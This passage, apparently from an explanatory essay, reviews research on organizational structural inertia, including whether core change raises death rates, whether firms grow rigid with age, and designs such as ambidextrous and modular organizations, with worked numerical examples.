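b(|x* − x|) + βb(|x* − x|) + β²b(|x* − x|) + … − c(x − x₀)

Here x₀ is the amount of reorganization they inherit, x is the amount they choose, and x* is the amount that would make the organization fit its situation. The benefit b shrinks as x gets further from x*. The number β is below 1, so benefits count for less the later they come. The cost c grows with the size of the adjustment and comes only once.

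The managers in this model weigh costs against benefits sensibly but ignore the further reorganizations that each one can provoke. A very small reorganization provokes none, and a drastic one may exhaust the firm's capacity to do any more. Those in between lead to others. Depending on how hard managers push for change and how strongly the organization resists, it may eventually stop changing, reorganize at a constant rate indefinitely, or change chaotically. In the chaotic case, managers might find no usable pattern even in a full record of their past reorganizations, so experience would not help them much.

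Parker and van Witteloostuijn treat two opposing views as special cases of their model. One is Hannan and Freeman's view that change is dangerous and inertia protects organizations, and the other is the common view in management writing that change is good and inertia is bad. Their results come from mathematics and simulation, and they leave open how many real organizations fit each case.

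## Does changing its core features kill an organization?

To find out how many organizations gain from reorganizing and how many lose, researchers need long records of organizations that changed and others that did not. For years few researchers had assembled them, and in 1990 Singh and Lumsden wrote that research on organizational change was only beginning to appear. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) list thirteen studies, on organizations as different as hospitals, wineries, radio stations and social movements. They report that most, but not all, of the researchers took their results to support structural inertia theory.

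A count like that doesn't show how dangerous change is. The thirteen studies also looked at very different changes, from a car maker's range of engines to a college's curriculum, and some are surely closer to the core than others.

A typical survival study follows the organizations of one kind in one place and records when each was founded, when it changed and when it died. The researchers then fit an equation such as

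death rate = exp(a + b × number of changes + c × size + …)

Each change multiplies the death rate by e^b. If b is 0, change doesn't affect the rate, and if b is about 0.7, each change doubles it.

### Two effects of the same change

In 1995 the sociologists William Barnett and Glenn Carroll argued that researchers should separate two effects that an equation like this combines. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) explain the distinction in *Labor Pains*. The process effect is the disruption caused by altering something deeply embedded, regardless of what replaces it. The content effect is the gain or loss from having the new arrangement instead of the old one. A college that replaces Latin with accounting may lose professors and applicants during the switch, which is a process effect. If it then attracts more students than it used to, that is a content effect. Structural inertia theory is mainly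 about the process effect, and it doesn't imply that the new arrangement is worse.

The two effects can pull in opposite directions, and then the answer depends on how long one waits. Suppose an organization has a death rate of 5% a year and a new strategy would lower it to 3%. Switching adds ten percentage points of risk at first, and this addition halves every year. The death rate t years after the switch is then

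0.03 + 0.10 × 2^(−t)

Of a hundred organizations that change their core features, about 81 are still alive after three years, compared with 86 of a hundred that don't. After ten years the figures are 64 and 61. The survival rates are equal at about seven years. A researcher would therefore conclude that change kills organizations if the study lasted three years, but that it helps slightly if the study lasted ten.

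### Newspapers and start-ups

*Resetting The Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) has the longest record, covering 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. It examined changes in features such as how often a newspaper came out. A change immediately raised a newspaper's death rate, and the added risk then declined over time. This pattern fits Hannan and Freeman's 1984 assumption that reorganizing exposes an old organization to the dangers of being new again.

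The decline is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It could appear merely because the frailest newspapers closed first, which can also make death rates fall with age.

In Silicon Valley, researchers could look more closely at what happens inside a firm when it changes. They interviewed the founders and chief executives of young technology companies, most of them no more than ten years old. Each founder described the model of employment they had had in mind at the start, and the current chief executive described the present one. The answers differed along three dimensions:

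- what would tie employees to the firm (a sense of belonging, interesting work or money)
- how the firm would choose them (for skills, long-term potential or cultural fit)
- how it would control their work (through peers, professional norms, formal procedures or direct oversight)

The researchers counted a firm as having changed its model if the founder and the chief executive gave different answers on any dimension, and about half the firms met that test.

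The 1984 list of core features doesn't include an organization's employment model, although the model overlaps with one item on the list, the form of authority. Hannan and colleagues argue that the employment model belongs to the core because it is part of the organization's identity, meaning what members and outsiders take for granted about the organization. A change that violates those expectations confuses people and often makes them angry. On this view, a firm risks less by replacing its products, or even its leader, than by going back on its understanding with its staff.

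They followed 154 of the firms until June 2001. In that time 28 died, meaning they disbanded, vanished without trace, or sold themselves in such poor shape that commentators regarded them as failures. Changing the employment model roughly tripled the death rate, but with only 28 deaths this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to about 9 times the normal rate. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference if the model stayed the same.

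The firms' market values partly fit this pattern. Among 42 firms that went public during the study, changing the model without bringing in an outside chief executive was associated with market value growing about 5% a month more slowly. After three years at that rate, a firm that had kept its model would be worth nearly six times as much as an otherwise identical firm that had changed it. But changing the model had no clear effect on whether a firm went public or on its value at the end of its first day of trading.

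One reason for the damage is that people leave. Baron and colleagues had turnover figures for 1991 to 1995 from 93 firms whose models they could classify. Their simplest equation is

√(annual turnover in %) = 2.594 + 0.660 × dimensions changed

This gives a turnover of about 7% a year for a firm that kept its model and about 21% for one that changed it on all three dimensions. (Baron and colleagues print a difference of 3.92 percentage points, but they get it by squaring the effect of the change alone, and their equation implies a difference of about 14.)

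The people who left seem to have been mostly long-serving staff. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years in the firm was 4.6 percentage points lower, after allowing for the firm's age and recent turnover. Long-serving staff know the routines, so losing them would make a firm less reliable in the way assumed in the 1984 theory. This harm is separate from that caused by the cascade of forced changes, and it occurs only if workers can quit.

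The effect also depended on which model a firm adopted. Turnover was especially high in firms that moved from one unusual mixture of answers to another. These firms suffered the disruption without gaining a more coherent model. Turnover was unusually low after a move from a bureaucratic model to the looser one common among Silicon Valley engineers, but only one firm in the data made that move. Hannan and colleagues also checked whether the kind of transition affected firm deaths, and found none that reliably made up for the harm of changing. They concede that some changes could still help, if the benefit is subtle or confined to a few firms.

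### Airlines and charities

Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, found something quite different. They studied U.S. airlines because airlines are under strong pressure to be reliable. Eastern, for example, guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle, and once, in 1961, it provided an extra plane for a single passenger. Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 airlines from 1962 to 1985. Of these, 62 died, counting those that other companies absorbed.

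They recorded four kinds of strategy change. Two concerned what an airline carried (passengers, mail, parcels or heavy freight), and two concerned whether it owned other businesses. The table converts their estimates into multiples of the death rate, on the assumption that the estimates are ordinary regression coefficients.

| Change of strategy | Times it happened | Estimated death rate after each such change | 95% margin |
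|---|---|---|---|
| From several products to one | 20 | 0.85 times normal | 0.46 to 1.56 |
| From one product to several | 25 | 1.30 times normal | 0.64 to 2.64 |
| Selling subsidiaries | 10 | 2.05 times normal | 0.69 to 6.11 |
| Diversifying into other businesses | 34 | 0.60 times normal | 0.26 to 1.39 |

All four margins include 1, so Kelly and Amburgey concluded that change was unrelated to survival. The margins are wide, but for three of the four changes they exclude a tripling of the death rate like the one in Silicon Valley.

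Perhaps these changes weren't very deep. The average airline got 91% of its revenue from its largest product, so adding or dropping a second one may not have disturbed it much. Kelly and Amburgey admit they missed other big changes of the period, such as the move from linear routes to hubs. They also suggest that airlines that change often may develop routines for changing.

Their method could also have hidden a real effect. They counted every change an airline had made up to that point, so in 1985 a change from 1965 weighed as much as one from the month before. If the danger fades, as it did among the Finnish newspapers, this would average a few bad years with many ordinary ones. Kelly and Amburgey also helped write *Resetting The Clock*, which allowed for a fading effect and found one.

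In both studies, one change made another of the same type more likely. Among the airlines, each earlier change multiplied the rate of repeating it by at least eight, although part of this increase may only reflect that some airlines were prone to change throughout. A leader who plans for one reorganization may therefore end up with several.

An early test of whether core change raises death rates gave mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey report that a 1986 study by Singh, House and Tucker found that voluntary organizations were more likely to die after changing their service area or sponsor, but not after changing their goals or structure. Hannan and Freeman put mission at the centre of the core, so their theory implies that changing goals should have been the most dangerous of the four. A plausible explanation is that a charity can rewrite its stated goals without doing anything differently,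 whereas a new sponsor controls its money. But if so, Hannan and Freeman's 1984 ranking is a poor guide to which changes are most dangerous.

Results for new leaders vary even more. Voluntary organizations that changed their chief executive had a lower death rate, while bringing in an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference in Silicon Valley. Hannan and colleagues report that earlier studies had found that a change of leader raised the death rate among newspapers and Californian savings and loan associations (banks that mostly lend for housing).

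### Organizations in trouble

These studies are hard to interpret mainly because organizations seldom change at random. Many change because they are already in trouble, and an organization in trouble is more likely to die whether or not it changes.

Suppose there are 100 weak organizations, each with a 20% chance of dying this year, and 100 sound ones, each with a 5% chance. Fifty of the weak ones and ten of the sound ones reorganize, and reorganizing has no effect on their chance of dying. The 60 that reorganized will have a death rate of 17.5%, and the 140 that did not will have one of about 10.4%. Reorganizing will then appear to raise the death rate by nearly 70%.

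Studies that measure performance instead of death face a second problem, which can make change look better than it is. For example, a radio station's audience share might average 5% but vary by luck between 3% and 7% from year to year. If the manager changes the format after a 3% year, the share will probably rise the next year even if the new format is no better, and the manager will credit the format. The share will probably fall after a 7% year, so a change made then will look harmful. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Henrich Greve's 1999 study of radio stations, one of the thirteen on Hannan and colleagues' list, showed that it is a real problem in measuring the effects of core change. A before-and-after comparison is therefore unreliable unless it accounts for how well the organization was doing before the change.

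Kelly and Amburgey allowed for each airline's age, size and degree of specialization, but not for its profits, which could bias their results in either direction. If failing airlines changed more often, change would look more dangerous than it was, which would strengthen their finding of no danger. But an airline needs money to buy other businesses, so diversifying could look safer than it was, hiding some real harm. An airline may also sell subsidiaries because it is short of money, which would make selling look more dangerous. The estimated death rate was indeed lower after diversifying and higher after selling, though neither differed reliably from normal.

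The Silicon Valley studies differ in how well they deal with the problem. Baron and colleagues could not tell when a firm had changed its model, and they acknowledge that high turnover might have caused the change. They have some evidence against this. Turnover was higher when a chief executive arrived or left, but most of that difference disappeared once they controlled for a change of model, as one would expect if new leaders drive people out by changing the model.

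In the survival study, Hannan and colleagues counted only deaths that came after the interviews, so the deaths could not have caused the changes. A hidden weakness in a firm could still have caused both its change and its death. They looked for such a weakness and found that only a firm's industry, revenue and age predicted whether it changed its model. Their equation already included industry and revenue. Founders and executives agreed that such changes were disruptive but disagreed about what had caused them.

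Their last argument is that if changing the model were only a sign of some deeper weakness, investors should have noticed the weakness when the firm went public and paid less for its shares. In fact the opening values were about the same, and the gap appeared later. I don't find this persuasive, because the same pattern would appear if investors discovered a weakness gradually. In the turnover study, firms that changed their model also tended to have layoffs and financial or legal turmoil. Controlling for those events didn't weaken the effect on turnover, which is reassuring, but turnover is very different from an organization's death.

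### When the environment has already changed

All of this evidence compares organizations that changed with organizations that stayed the same, but staying the same can also be risky. After its environment shifts, an organization that keeps its old arrangement may lose clients or money every month, so a risky change could still be the better choice.

The airlines went through such a shift in October 1978, when Congress ended a federal board's control over entry, exit and prices in the industry. Many more airlines died in the following years, but many more also started up, and the death rate did not rise. The airlines also did not change strategy more often. Allowing for each airline's history, the rate at which they diversified into other businesses fell by almost 90%.

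Kelly and Amburgey count this as evidence against structural inertia theory because they think it predicts more change after an upheaval. That reading seems strange, since Hannan and Freeman defined inertia as reorganizing much more slowly than the environment changes. Airlines that kept the same strategy through deregulation look like a good example of inertia. But Kelly and Amburgey also suggest that the airlines were moving money back into flying, where deregulation had created new opportunities. If so, the airlines were adapting in ways the four measures didn't capture.

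Other populations responded differently. Kelly and Amburgey cite a study of 389 voluntary organizations in Toronto, which changed core features more often during two periods of new legislation, and a study of 756 day care centres in the same city, which changed less often when borrowing became more expensive. A shift can therefore increase an organization's need to change while reducing its ability to do so, as when a centre can't afford the loan it would need.

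In *Organizational Environments in Flux*, Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001) studied hospitals and savings and loan associations in California after sudden changes in regulation. They argue that such changes make an organization's routine responses useless and force it to adjust or suffer serious consequences, so the content effect of a core change is more likely to be positive. The work they cite for this includes Haveman's 1992 study of savings and loan associations.

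In a 1996 study, also on the list of thirteen, Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac examined liberal arts colleges, many of which added vocational programmes as students' preferences moved that way. This change resembles Hannan and Freeman's own example of one that should be very hard, but Kraatz and Zajac found no harm to enrolment or survival.

The evidence favours a limited version of the theory. Changing a core feature can raise the death rate for a time, and the best estimates range from no detectable increase to about a threefold one. The evidence of harm is strongest when the change breaks an understanding with the people who do the work, and weakest when the change responds to conditions that have already shifted. These studies date from 1984 to 2006 and mostly cover small organizations, many of them young, which had little influence over their surroundings and few reserves to draw on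 while they reorganized.

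## Do organizations grow more rigid with age, and does that kill them when conditions shift?

Many of the organizations in those studies were young, but structural inertia theory implies that organizations grow more rigid as they age. Someone who calls an old firm rigid may mean that it changes less than younger firms do, that it no longer suits its surroundings, or that it is more likely to die. These claims are separate, because a firm that rarely changes can still suit a stable market, and one that has lost touch with its customers can survive for years on its savings. The 1984 theory predicts that organizations die at a lower rate as they age, even though they become more inert.

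### Do older organizations change less?

Patents show what a firm's researchers were working on and when, so they can be used to track how the firm changes. Sørensen and Stuart (2000), in *Aging, obsolescence, and organizational innovation*, used them to study semiconductor and biotechnology firms. After allowing for size, they found that older firms took out more patents but tended to elaborate what they already knew. The older firms built more on their own earlier patents and on older technology, and their inventions had less influence on what others did next.

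In strategy+business' *How Organizational Aging Affects Innovation*, Stuart gives an example from the early 1990s, when computerized methods of exploring chemical compounds changed how companies looked for drugs. Start-ups led the way, while big pharmaceutical companies were slow to adopt the methods, partly because their chemists felt threatened and internal politics kept money away from the new work. Eli Lilly entered the field in 1994 by buying a smaller company.

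So whether older firms change less depends on how one measures change. In *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos describe an organization as a list of features and measure the distance between two designs by the number of features that differ. If a firm alters three features in a year, its speed is 3. They say an organization has age-related structural inertia if the highest speed it could reach falls as it gets older. The 1984 definition instead compares an organization's speed with that of its environment, so a firm that slows down every year isn't inert in that sense if it still changes faster than its market.

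They then returned to Sørensen and Stuart's biotechnology data and followed 61 firms from 1987 to 1994. They described each patent by the technology classes of the earlier patents it cited, using 2,458 classes in all. They measured a firm's speed as roughly how far its whole collection of patents moved across these classes in a year. Speed fell with age until firms were about 20, and there were hardly any data on older firms. Between ages 5 and 15, speed dropped by about 5.4 classes when they compared each firm with its younger self, but by only about 1.7 when they compared firms of different ages in the same year. The smaller figure may be safer, because the first comparison also picks up any slowdown across the whole industry as the firms aged.

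The formula can also make firms with many patents look slower than they are, because it averages over every patent a firm holds and counts those it already held as zero. Suppose two firms each add two patents that lie 12 classes from anything they had before. If one firm now holds 12 patents, its speed is 24/12, or 2. If the other holds 120, its speed is 0.2, although its new patents are just as far from its earlier ones. Le Mens and his co-authors allowed for the size of the collection and got the same result with other measures of speed, so this probably doesn't explain the whole decline. They also had to assume, without testing it, that a firm's patents mirror its structure and that biotechnology firms always move as fast as they can. The data are decent evidence that older firms' inventions change more slowly, but weaker evidence that their structures do.

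### Why they might slow down

*Age-Related Structural Inertia* argues that organizations grow more rigid with age because people resist changing arrangements they have lived with for a long time. In a three-year-old firm, nobody has had more than three years to get used to its arrangements. If 20% of the staff leave each year at random, about a third of the people in an older firm will have been there for at least five years (0.8⁵ is 0.33). Their resistance slows change, which gives everyone longer to get used to the existing arrangements and slows change further.

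If 40% of staff leave each year, only about 8% stay for five years, so high turnover should keep an organization flexible. In Silicon Valley, losing long-serving staff appeared to be part of how change damages organizations. If both findings are right, long-serving staff make an organization both reliable and hard to change.

de Figueiredo, Rawley and Rider (2015), in *Why Are Firms Rigid?*, tried to find out what holds older firms back. They studied 2,814 hedge fund firms between 1994 and 2005. Older firms were less likely to launch a fund that differed substantially from their existing ones. The authors considered several possible causes and worked out what pattern of returns each should leave behind:

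- If investors distrust new ventures by old firms, an old firm will need an unusually good record before it can launch. Older firms that launch should therefore have done better beforehand.
- If launching is more costly for old firms, they will attempt only their very best ideas, and their new funds should do better afterwards. (The returns in the data don't include the cost of launching.)
- If internal politics distorts the choice, old firms will reject some good ideas and approve some bad ones, and their results afterwards should be worse.

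Older firms did worse both before and after launching a new fund, which de Figueiredo and his co-authors attributed to internal politics. This is plausible because a firm's funds usually share the same salespeople, so the manager of an old fund gets less of their time when a new one opens.

The inference assumes that old and young firms have equally good ideas to choose from. If old firms run out of good ideas, their new funds will disappoint even without any politics. The study offers fairly convincing evidence that investors' distrust was not the main obstacle, but weaker evidence about what was.

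### Do they fit their surroundings worse?

Some evidence suggests that organizations grow more rigid with age. Balasubramanian and Lee (2008) found that the technical quality of patents falls with a firm's age, and falls faster in fields where technology is moving quickly, as one would expect if older firms were failing to keep up. Loderer and Waelchli (2010), in *Firm Age and Performance*, found that as firms age, profitability declines, costs rise, assets become obsolete and research spending falls. They suggest growing rigidity as one explanation. Part of the decline in profits may be regression to the mean, though, because firms often list on a stock exchange just after doing unusually well.

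In *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos say that an organization starts to become obsolete when the speed at which it can adapt falls below the speed at which its audience's tastes change, and stays below it. Suppose, for example, that tastes change by 2 units a year, and that a new firm can adapt by 6 units a year but loses a tenth of its speed every year. It falls behind after about ten and a half years. If tastes changed by only 1 unit a year, it would keep up for 17 years. If its speed levelled off at 3 units a year instead of continuing to fall, it might never become obsolete in either case.

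A firm that falls behind won't necessarily die soon. In this theory, an organization's death rate depends on its stock of money, goodwill and other resources, which may keep growing for a while after the firm has lost touch with what people want. Experience also makes the firm better at selling what it has.

### Do they die more often?

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) examined more than 25,000 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. They found that the death rate was about the same at every age. Under a constant death rate λ, the share of companies still alive after t years is e^(−λt), and half are gone after 0.69/λ years. They estimated this half-life at 7 to 12 years, typically about 10.

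Daepp and colleagues count a company as born when it first reports sales in the database, which may be long after its founding, and as dead when it stops reporting them. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together account for 8%. Still, when the researchers separated mergers from other deaths, they found a roughly constant rate for each.

The rate cannot stay constant forever. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at 10% a year, about 4,500 of a hundred million companies would reach age 100 and none would reach 200. But several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted centuries. One Japanese firm, Kongo Gumi, traced its founding to 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

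Loderer and Waelchli (2013), in *The End of the Corporate Life Cycle*, studied similar companies and found that older ones were less likely to fail or be bought. They followed 10,219 listed American firms from 1978 to 2009 and measured age from incorporation. They estimated that between ages 5 and 25, an otherwise average firm's yearly chance of financial failure falls from 2.7% to 2.0%, and its chance of being bought by another company falls from 4.8% to 3.9%. These results may not conflict much with those of Daepp and colleagues, because the total risk drops by only about a fifth over twenty years, which could be hard to distinguish from a constant rate. Loderer and Waelchli also left out firms in their first five years on the stock exchange, when Daepp and colleagues saw fewer deaths than a constant rate predicts.

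Neither result shows that older firms adapt well. Loderer and Waelchli attribute the lower failure rate to learning, established reputations and easier borrowing. They think buyers lose interest in old firms because those firms have little room to grow. A firm could become more rigid as it ages and still survive because of these advantages.

If so, the advantages should matter less when conditions turn bad, and Loderer and Waelchli found some evidence of this. In distressed industries, where the typical firm's sales were falling and its shares had lost more than 30%, older firms were more likely to fail. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the pattern structural inertia theory predicts, in which age protects a firm in ordinary times and endangers it when conditions shift. But Loderer and Waelchli's explanation is mostly financial. They argue that older firms specialize, hold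 little spare cash and own assets that are hard to sell in a slump. A slump also isn't necessarily an environmental shift, because customers may want the same product again once it ends.

The death rate can fall as organizations age even if they aren't getting stronger and none started out frailer than the rest, as the management scholar Daniel Levinthal pointed out in 1991. Suppose each organization starts with two units of savings and dies when it has none. Each year it has a 45% chance of gaining one unit and a 55% chance of losing one, so its savings shrink on average. About 30% die in the first two years, 21% of the survivors die in the next two, and 17% of the remainder die in the two after that. The death rate falls because the organizations still alive are those that had good luck early on.

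Le Mens and colleagues think this may explain why death rates among old organizations usually fall with age if researchers ignore size, but tend to rise once they control for it. Size is a rough measure of savings, so controlling for it removes part of the effect of luck. The team also fitted a model like the one above to American breweries, adding a term that allowed performance to decline at older ages. They found a decline among 929 brewpubs, but the results for 553 microbreweries were inconclusive. Even for the brewpubs, the extra term improved the model's fit only slightly.

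In *Paradise Lost*, Kitts (2009) used American communes from 1609 to 1965 to separate the ageing of organizations from the ageing of their designs. He found strong evidence that communes become less likely to fail as they mature, then later decline from within. He found weaker evidence that old designs became obsolete, or that changes in the surroundings made the obsolescence worse.

It seems likely that older firms make less adventurous changes, and fairly likely that many of them fit their surroundings less well. But listed companies generally don't die more often as they get older. The limited evidence that age adds danger comes mainly from bad times and from studies that try to remove the effects of savings and luck.

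### Levinthal's rugged landscapes

Age may not be the main reason some organizations cope badly with a shift. In his 1997 simulation, *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, Levinthal looked at how strongly an organization's features depend on one another. He borrowed a model that the biologist Stuart Kauffman had used to study evolution.

The model describes an organization by N yes-or-no choices, such as whether to own its factories. How much each choice contributes to the organization's performance also depends on K of the other choices. The computer draws these contributions at random, and an organization's overall performance affects its chance of survival. Each organization tries small changes and keeps those that help, as *Interactions between dynamic team composition and coordination* (2024) describes. It stops when no small change would improve its performance. The form it has then is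 called a peak, though other forms may perform better.

If K is 0, each choice can be judged alone and there is only one peak, which an organization can reach from anywhere by fixing one choice at a time. With ten choices that all affect one another, there are 1,024 possible forms. A form is a peak if it beats the ten forms that differ from it by one choice. Each of those eleven is equally likely to be the best, so on average one form in eleven is a peak, or about 93 in total. Where an organization ends up then depends on where it started, so founding decisions have a lasting effect even if nobody in the organization is attached to them.

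An invented example shows why a shift is dangerous in the second case. A shop with trained staff, high prices and a central site earns 10. A shop with few staff, low prices and a suburban site earns 8. Any mixture earns 4, since nobody wants high prices without service. Then customers lose interest in service, so the first shop earns 6 and the second earns 9. The first shop's owner would like to switch, but changing any one feature cuts earnings from 6 to 4. An owner who judges each step by its results will change nothing. If each feature affected earnings independently, the owner could change them one by one and gain each time.

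In Levinthal's simulation, tightly coupled organizations, whose features strongly affect one another, failed at high rates when the environment changed. Their survival was strongly associated with successful reorientation, a move to a substantially different form. Loosely coupled organizations showed no such association because they could adapt through small local changes. The association covers only reorientations that succeeded, so it doesn't show that a tightly coupled organization should risk one.

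Tight coupling resembles intricacy in the cascade model but causes harm differently. In Levinthal's argument, an organization could change its features quickly and without resistance and still get stuck on a poor peak, because it evaluates only small steps. The argument is therefore weaker for an organization that could accurately assess forms very different from its own, since it would have less reason to stay there.

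### How often do conditions have to shift?

Whether selection favours rigid or flexible organizations depends partly on how often conditions shift. In a hypothetical example, a rigid organization has a 99% chance of surviving a calm period and a 30% chance of surviving a shift, while a flexible one has a 95% chance of surviving a calm period and an 80% chance of surviving a shift. A type "wins" if its share of the survivors tends towards 100%.

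Suppose first that each shift strikes all organizations at once. In a calm period, the ratio of rigid to flexible organizations rises by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. In a shift, it falls by a factor of 0.80/0.30, or about 2.67. It takes about 23.8 calm periods to offset one shift, because 1.042^23.8 is about 2.67. The two types therefore break even when one period in 24.8, or about 4.0%, brings a shift. If shifts are more frequent, flexible organizations outnumber rigid ones in the long run.

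Now suppose that shifts strike each organization separately, and let s be the chance that a given organization meets one in a given period. In a large population, the share of rigid organizations that survives each period is

0.99(1 − s) + 0.30s = 0.99 − 0.69s

For flexible organizations it is

0.95(1 − s) + 0.80s = 0.95 − 0.15s

These are equal when 0.04 = 0.54s, so s is about 7.4%. Rigid organizations can survive nearly twice as many shifts if the shifts don't all happen at the same time.

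The difference arises because separate shifts miss some organizations by luck, while a shared shift hits them all. Suppose there are a hundred organizations of each type and the shift rate is 5%, between the two thresholds. After 20 periods, about 25 rigid and 30 flexible organizations survive if there is one shift and it strikes everyone. If shifts strike each organization separately at the same rate, about 40 rigid and 31 flexible ones survive. In that case, about 36 of the rigid organizations never meet a shift, and they account for 29 of the 40 rigid survivors. Flexible organizations gain much less from avoiding a shift because a shift harms them less.

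Some real shifts are shared, such as the deregulation that reached every American airline at once, while others, such as the loss of a main customer, may hit a single firm. The thresholds also depend on how deadly a shift is. If large reserves raised the rigid type's chance of surviving a shift from 0.30 to 0.60, the threshold for shared shifts would rise from 4.0% to about 12.5%.

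## Can an organization be both reliable and quick to change?

Suppose an organization has a 98% chance of surviving a calm period, nearly as good as the rigid type's, and an 80% chance of surviving a shift, the same as the flexible type's. It would do better than the flexible type however rare shifts are. If shifts strike every organization at once, it would also do better than the rigid type as long as at least about one period in 100 brings a shift. The flexible type needs about one in 25 to do better than the rigid type. A way around the tradeoff would therefore be worth having even if it had some drawbacks, and organizational researchers have proposed several.

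### Armies and unions

In 1984, Hannan and Freeman discussed organizations that seem to change a great deal in a short time and still function, which is awkward for their theory. An army can go from peacetime to war, and a union from ordinary bargaining to a strike, much faster than either could invent a new way of working.

Hannan and Freeman replied that an organization like this has a stock of routines and rules for switching between them, and that both the stock and the rules are inert. An army that has trained for tank battles can start one quickly, but it can't quickly become good at fighting guerrillas. The organization also has to train heavily to stay good at the routines it isn't using.

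This reply seems right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender could describe almost any fast change as a switch between existing routines. A fair test would require listing an organization's routines before the shift. The reply also implies that a second set of routines protects an organization only against the shifts it has prepared for. If the organization in the example had trained for only half the shifts and did as badly as the rigid type in the rest, shifts would have to occur about once every 50 periods for it to do better than the rigid type overall.

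### Exploration and exploitation

Organizations also have a reason to let their spare routines decay. March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) distinguished exploitation, refining what an organization already does, from exploration, searching for new possibilities. Exploitation brings results sooner and more surely. An organization that learns from its results will therefore put more effort into exploitation, get better at it, and find the alternatives still less attractive, even if nobody resists change. March concluded that learning can be effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run.

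He illustrated part of the problem with a simulation in which reality consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Fifty members start with beliefs that are no better than guesses, and the organization has an official code of beliefs that starts blank. In each period, members may adopt the code's beliefs where theirs differ, and the code may move towards the majority view among members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Members can't check their own beliefs or the code against reality directly.

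Eventually everyone agrees, though sometimes on things that are false. Organizations whose members adopted the code slowly ended up knowing more, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. If 100 members disagree with the code and each has a 90% chance of adopting its view in each period, on average only one still disagrees after two periods, provided the code hasn't changed. If the chance is 10%, 81 still disagree. The most knowledgeable organizations had a code that learned quickly from members who learned slowly.

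The model's rules also mean that once everyone agrees, no member knows more than the code, so no belief changes again, even if reality does. This is an extreme case, because real employees see some of reality for themselves and new recruits bring different beliefs. But it shows how an organization could become uniform by learning well and then be unable to notice when reality changes.

### Quality certificates and new inventions

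Some firms have deliberately made their work more reproducible, so researchers can test whether doing so reduces exploration. Under ISO 9000, an international standard from 1987, an outside body certifies that a firm documents its procedures and follows them. This is close to what Hannan and Freeman meant by accountability and reproducibility.

In *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), the management scholars Mary Benner and Michael Tushman compared such certificates with patents in the photography and paint industries from 1980 to 1999. They measured how much each firm's patents drew on knowledge used in its earlier ones. Knowledge at Wharton reports that as photography firms gained certificates, they took out significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge new to them. Even patents that drew up to nearly 40% of their content from old knowledge gave way to patents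 that drew 80% or more from it. The effect in paint was similar but weaker.

Photography was moving from film to digital, so its firms were narrowing their search just when they needed to widen it. Benner's follow-up, *Dynamic or static capabilities?* (2009), examined the industry's new digital products over a decade. Firms that made more use of these practices responded less to new generations of digital technology, and the effect was larger for established film companies than for newcomers. But firms chose whether to seek certificates, and a company that had already decided to make more profit from film might have sought more of them. In that case, the certificates would be partly a result of that decision.

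A more recent study, *Process Institutionalization Crowds Out Innovativeness?* (Yiu, Lam and Yeung, 2021), seems to contradict these findings. It covered 114 large American manufacturers, with 3,172 yearly observations starting in 1987. Firms spent a larger share of their sales revenue on research and development after receiving their first ISO 9000 certificate. The evidence is weak, because the result was significant only at the 10% level and the share can also rise when sales fall.

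Both findings could be true. Yiu and colleagues measured how much firms spent on research, while Benner and Tushman measured how new the results were. A camera company could double its research budget and spend all of it on better film. Yiu and colleagues also found that the increase was smaller in recessions and in industries with fluctuating sales. They take this as a sign that certified firms respond well to their surroundings, but firms may most need to look for something new when their market is unstable.

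### Separate units for old and new business

If strict procedures help one part of a firm and harm another, the firm could separate the two. Tushman and Charles O'Reilly proposed this design in the 1990s and called it an ambidextrous organization. Benner and Tushman (2015) explain it in *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award*. One unit runs the existing business under tight procedures, while another looks for new technologies and customers under looser ones. The units connect only at the few points where each can use something the other has, and a senior team has to manage the contradictions between them.

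Benner and Tushman cite 3M as a warning of what can happen without such protection. In 2001 a new chief executive brought in Six Sigma, a programme for reducing defects by measuring and standardizing work. His successor later said that valuing sameness more than creativity could undermine a company like 3M. Benner and Tushman admit that such anecdotes cannot establish causation.

*Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity* (2019) statistically pooled the results of 114 studies covering 33,492 organizations. Separation helped firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, especially in high-technology industries, but service firms did better without it.

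Balancing the two activities doesn't guarantee good results, though. *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (2013), an earlier meta-analysis, found that the link between ambidexterity and performance depended heavily on the setting and the research method. The link was stronger when researchers measured performance by opinion rather than accounting figures, and when they observed firms at only one point in time. Both patterns are reasons for caution, because managers who are pleased with their firm may rate everything about it highly, and a successful firm can more easily afford to explore.

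Separation also leaves the old unit as rigid as before. The firm changes by moving money and people from the old unit to the new one, much as a government can adapt by closing one agency and opening another. The firm's leaders therefore need enough power to take resources from a large unit that still earns most of the money.

An organization may change how it spends money without changing how people work. Clark Gilbert studied eight newspapers that faced competition from digital news. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Unbundling the structure of inertia*, the newspapers put more resources into responding to the threat, but their routines became more rigid at the same time. Schwarz, Yang and colleagues (2018) also argue in *A classification of structural inertia* that inertia comes in several types. They found that the risk of failure differed by type among 755 listed Taiwanese firms between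 2000 and 2011. A single measure of inertia would therefore hide the difference between how readily a firm changes its budget and how readily it changes its routines.

### Modular structure

A modular organization goes further and divides all its work into units that deal with one another only through a few fixed arrangements, called interfaces. Suppose a newspaper's editors send its printers one finished file every evening, in an agreed format. The editors can then reorganize their desks, and the printers can replace their presses, without telling each other. In the cascade model's terms, the structure has low intricacy, so a change in one unit seldom forces changes elsewhere. Levinthal's results for loosely coupled organizations also support the idea.

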